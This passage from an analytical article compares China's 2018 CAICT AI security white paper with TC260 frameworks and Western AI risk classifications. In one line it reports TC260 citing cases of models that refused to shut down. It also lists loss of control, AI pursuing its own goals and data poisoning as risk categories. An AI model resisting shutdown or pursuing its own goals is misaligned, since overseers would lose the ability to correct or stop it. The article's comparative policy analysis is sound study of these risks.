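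Two similarities with the white paper are more specific. TC260's preface to version 3.0 says that security risks in cyberspace are being transmitted to the physical world, which is close to the white paper's sentence about transmission. Both documents also address the supply chain. CAICT made controlling it a management measure, while TC260 lists the loss of foreign chips, software and services as a risk and blames export controls by "certain countries". Neither similarity proves that TC260 drew on the white paper. It could have reached the first idea by watching AI move into cars and robots, and the export controls are enough to explain the second.

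The Personal Information Protection Law does not prove the white paper's influence either. CAICT asked the government to "speed up" unified legislation, which suggests that the idea was already being discussed, and many others had reasons to want such a law.

The missing citations are also only weak evidence against influence, because Chinese policy documents often omit their sources. For example, when TC260 describes models that refused to shut down, it attributes the cases only to "relevant industry reports". Drafting records, or testimony from someone who worked on the framework, could settle whether its drafters consulted the white paper.

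## How the scheme compares with Western classifications of AI risk

Western classifications of AI risk sort risks differently from CAICT's and from one another, so the white paper had no agreed Western standard to meet. Some sort risks by whether anyone intended the harm, others by its severity or the part of life it affects. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reviewed overviews of catastrophic AI risk and found their choice of categories "fairly subjective".

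### Western work of 2016 to 2018

Seven months before the date on the white paper, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, divided the threats from hostile uses of AI into three domains:

- Digital security covers cyberattacks, including attacks on AI systems through poisoned data.
- Physical security covers attacks with drones and autonomous weapons, and attacks that make self-driving cars crash.
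- Political security covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and deception, for example with manipulated videos.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by 26 authors, considers only cases in which someone uses AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine another party's security. This excludes much of what CAICT included, such as mass unemployment, which is an indirect effect, and algorithmic bias, which is unintentional. The report also leaves out races in which competing developers neglect safety, though it calls such threats "real, important, and urgent".

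Categories can overlap even when there is a clear rule about intent. The self-driving car with poisoned training data falls under digital security because of the poisoning and under physical security because of the crash.

Brundage and colleagues left accidents to the neighbouring field of AI safety, which they describe as the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their designers and users intend without causing unintended harm. For this field they cite works including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on accidents by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. Dario Amodei contributed to both papers, so the split between attacks and accidents looks more like a division of labour than a disagreement. The news recommender that learns to spread alarming stories is clearly an AI safety problem under this definition, because its designers never wanted that result, but CAICT gave it no clear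 place in its categories.

CAICT's white paper put attacks and accidents into one scheme, which is natural in Chinese because *anquan* means both "security" and "safety". It also included unemployment, and its list was broader than the one in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Brundage and colleagues published the same year.

### Current schemes

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by degree of risk. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a study of government and company policies, describes the Act's tiers as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, with further duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A system's tier determines what the law requires of it. CAICT's categories give no such guidance, because "data risk" can range from a few mislabelled photographs to the exposure of 2.5 million people's records. The grading scheme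 that TC260 added in 2025 is closer to the European approach.

According to Chin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also names kinds of risk for the most capable models: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

A database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is much broader. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) extracts 1,725 risks from 74 documents and classifies them by cause and by type of hazard or harm. The causal labels record whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The hazard and harm labels cover seven domains with 24 subdomains.

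Separate labels for cause and harm avoid much of the mixing in CAICT's list. Someone who adds doctored samples to a car's training set creates a risk that is human, intentional and pre-deployment. If the attacker instead feeds false information to a car already in use, only the timing label changes, to post-deployment. The labels also cover an employer who replaces clerks with software. The cause is intentional even without malice, because "intentional" here means that the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal. The harm belongs under inequality and declining job quality.

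Some risks still span several domains, and Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether independent users would sort new risks the same way. Two officials using this scheme to count incidents might also classify them differently.

The average framework in the database covers eight of the 24 subdomains. By a generous count, the white paper's six definitions touch eleven:

- discrimination, unequal performance across groups, and toxic content
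- privacy and system vulnerabilities
- false information
- influence at scale, and cyberattacks and weapons
- inequality and declining job quality
- lack of robustness and lack of transparency

A strict coder would probably find fewer domains, but CAICT's coverage was not narrow. Its definitions entirely omit only one domain, human-computer interaction, which concerns overreliance on AI and the loss of human autonomy. The Chinese original was ineligible for the database because Slattery and colleagues excluded documents not in English.

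*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm comes about, into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which result from wide deployment across society and the economy. It classes job losses as a systemic risk, so they can occur without a fault or an attacker. The early evidence it cites shows no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. The report is not purely Western, since China was among the more than 30 countries and international organisations that nominated members of its advisory panel, although the panel gave only technical feedback.

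The table below gives approximate matches. Its last four rows are concerns that have no category of their own among the white paper's six.

| White paper, 2018 | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Slattery and colleagues, 2026 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network security | digital security | system vulnerabilities; cyberattacks | cyberattacks |
| Data security | digital (poisoned data); political (privacy); bias excluded | discrimination; privacy; system vulnerabilities | no section on bias or privacy |
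| Algorithm security | accidents excluded | lack of robustness; lack of transparency | reliability challenges |
| Information security | political security | toxic content; misinformation; disinformation | AI-generated content; influence and manipulation |
| Societal security | physical security, for deliberate injury; unemployment excluded | inequality and declining job quality | labour market impacts |
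| National security | physical (weapons); political (propaganda) | weapons; influence at scale | influence and manipulation; no section on military use |
| *Loss of control* | no separate domain | AI pursuing its own goals | loss of control |
| *Weapons of mass destruction* | no separate domain | weapon development and mass harm | biological and chemical risks |
| *Environmental harm* | no separate domain | environmental harm | no section |
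| *Dependence on foreign technology* | no separate domain | none; nearest is concentration of power | no section |

### Risks missing from one side

The definitions and recommendations in DigiChina's translation do not mention AI systems escaping human control, weapons of mass destruction, or environmental damage from AI. The untranslated chapter on risks might mention them. CAICT's team certainly knew that people had long worried about powerful machines, because the paper's discussion of what AI security means opens with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from 1942, and the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk helped to launch. The Shanghai Initiative also raised self-replicating machines in the same month, so the omission from the six definitions was probably a judgement about priorities.

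Comparing the white paper with Western lists from 2025 or 2026 would make the omission look worse than it was, because 69 of the 74 documents in the MIT database appeared after 2020. Some of the evidence dates only from 2025, when, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

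Nobody had such test results in 2018. The report that Brundage and colleagues published that February also excluded from its main scope the consequences of AI that surpasses humans at every task. Its summary of physical threats includes drones but not biological weapons. It is fairer to compare the white paper with that report, and to compare recent Western lists with TC260's recent frameworks, which include both loss of control and weapons.

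A gap in the table can also come from a decision about scope. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and to complement other assessments. Without that explanation, a reader might conclude from the table that CAICT cared more about privacy in 2018 than an international group of experts did in 2026.

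Dependence on foreign technology is one Chinese concern that is harder to find in Western lists. CAICT treated it as a matter of management, not as one of the six risks. The nearest subdomain in the MIT database is the concentration of power and resources among the owners of powerful AI systems, which has more to do with inequality than with a country's supply of chips.

American policy treats a rival's access to the supply chain as a danger, while the white paper treats lack of access as a risk. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes U.S. export controls that restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips.

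The other concern is the security of the political system. Western lists also include political threats, but they usually differ on who or what is threatened. For Brundage and colleagues, political security involves privacy, freedom from manipulation, and the ability of democracies to sustain truthful public debate. AIR 2024 has a category for deterring democratic participation, which includes discouraging people from voting and fits European and American policy better than Chinese policy. A forged video of a national leader could be a political risk under any of these schemes, but if Zhong's reading of the white paper's definition is right, an accurate report that disrupted the government's work would count only under the white paper's scheme.

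### Chinese, European and American rules side by side

Unlike experts' lists of the risks that worry them, government rules show which risks governments have acted on. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* is based on a line-by-line reading of eight government policies and 16 policies from nine AI developers. The government documents were five Chinese regulations and guidelines, two EU laws, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The researchers grouped the risks by hand, without language models, into 314 detailed types, 45 mid-level categories, 16 broader groups and four main headings.

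The Chinese rules covered 23 of the 45 mid-level categories. The EU's also covered 23, but that figure includes recitals, the non-binding passages that explain a law's aims. The AI Act's binding requirements covered seven. The study reports seven categories common to China, the EU and the United States, but its text names ten, including privacy violations, discrimination, automated decision-making and the unsafe operation of autonomous systems. CAICT had named privacy and biased data as risks in 2018.

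Only China's rules included "disrupting social order." This category covers subverting state authority and damaging state interests, so it is close to the political half of the white paper's national security category. This is good evidence that Chinese regulators share this concern, but not that they took it from CAICT.

In the study, only the American order, issued by President Biden and since rescinded, had a category for displacing or disempowering workers. The Chinese rules in the study did not include structural unemployment, although CAICT's white paper had made it part of societal security in 2018. The white paper is therefore a poor guide to Chinese regulation, which covers work less broadly and content in far more detail.

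These counts record only whether a document mentions a risk, not how strictly anyone enforces rules about it or how much harm those rules prevent.

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for agreement between the United States and China in 44 documents they collected in April 2024. Thirty were Chinese and 14 were American, and they included policies, draft laws and company papers. Researchers who read both languages took 430 passages from the originals, 241 Chinese and 189 American, and coded them by type of risk and type of governance. Two of the researchers then graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

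| Overlap | Types of risk |
|---|---|
| Strong | limited transparency to users; poor reliability |
| Moderate | lack of robustness; bias; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | privacy |

Most of the areas of agreement would fit under the white paper's network, data and algorithm security. The weak result for privacy is more surprising, since every government in AIR 2024 names privacy violations. One possible explanation is that governments mean different things by "privacy". Slattery and colleagues point out that it can mean protection against a model leaking personal data or freedom from government surveillance. Siddiqui and colleagues discuss only the strong and moderate areas in detail, so their study doesn't show whether this is the reason.

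On dangerous capabilities, CAICT tested what a model would say, while the Biden order focused on whether AI would help people develop chemical or biological weapons beyond what they could already do with the internet. In a 2024 safety benchmark, CAICT placed hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same group of legal violations as gambling and pornography. It later renamed the heading to refer to bottom lines and red lines. CAICT's 2018 definition of information security had also concerned content.

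The American half of this comparison relies heavily on an order that is no longer in force, and on the Chinese side, TC260 first published its governance framework after the researchers had finished their analysis. Their grades are careful judgements about the policies of early 2024, but the researchers did not calculate how consistently different people would have coded the passages.

### Whose security the scheme protects

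Critics can argue that the white paper gives priority to protecting the state. The risks it lists include threats to the political system, and the security applications it describes include censorship and public opinion monitoring.

Western schemes classify much of this as harm. The MIT database lists "automated censorship and propaganda" and malicious surveillance as misuse of AI. Brundage and colleagues put surveillance and social manipulation under threats to political security, and considered them most serious in authoritarian states. A program that monitors what citizens write online could therefore be a security tool in CAICT's scheme and a security threat in Brundage and colleagues' scheme. AIR 2024 says that efforts under current Chinese rules to make companies avoid content such as "undermining national unity" amount to censorship.

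Official doctrine gives the critics some support. *新时代的中国国家安全*, the national security white paper from China's State Council Information Office (2025), has a heading that makes the people's security the purpose, followed by one that puts political security first. It came out seven years after CAICT's paper and covers national security as a whole, so it is better evidence of the setting than of what CAICT's team intended.

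Western governments and experts also treat AI as a matter of national security. Two months before the date on CAICT's paper, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), which listed national security uses of AI, including cybersecurity, information security, economic statecraft, defence, intelligence and homeland security. American export controls on chips are based on similar reasoning.

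The United States, like China, counts protective uses of AI as part of safety. Siddiqui and colleagues found strong overlap on this point, and the Biden order told agencies to test the use of AI to find and fix flaws in important software. CAICT's network protection is the same idea. But the American examples in the Siddiqui study concern software flaws and weapons threats, so they do not help justify the monitoring of public opinion.

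Content controls are also common in the West. At least 12 of the 13 sets of company policies in AIR 2024 prohibit harassment, monetised sexual content and the sexual abuse of children. Much of the material Baidu filtered in 2018 was pornography, which many Western companies would also restrict. The dispute is over political speech and whether the state may decide that criticism is a security risk.

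The white paper covers loss of privacy, biased data, injury and unemployment, all of which harm ordinary people, and it proposes remedies. This is good evidence against the claim that CAICT cared only about the state.

The white paper's recommendations would protect people from companies, criminals and faulty products. They single out large internet platforms for supervision because those platforms hold so much data, but they encourage the government to use AI to watch the public and propose no limit on that use.
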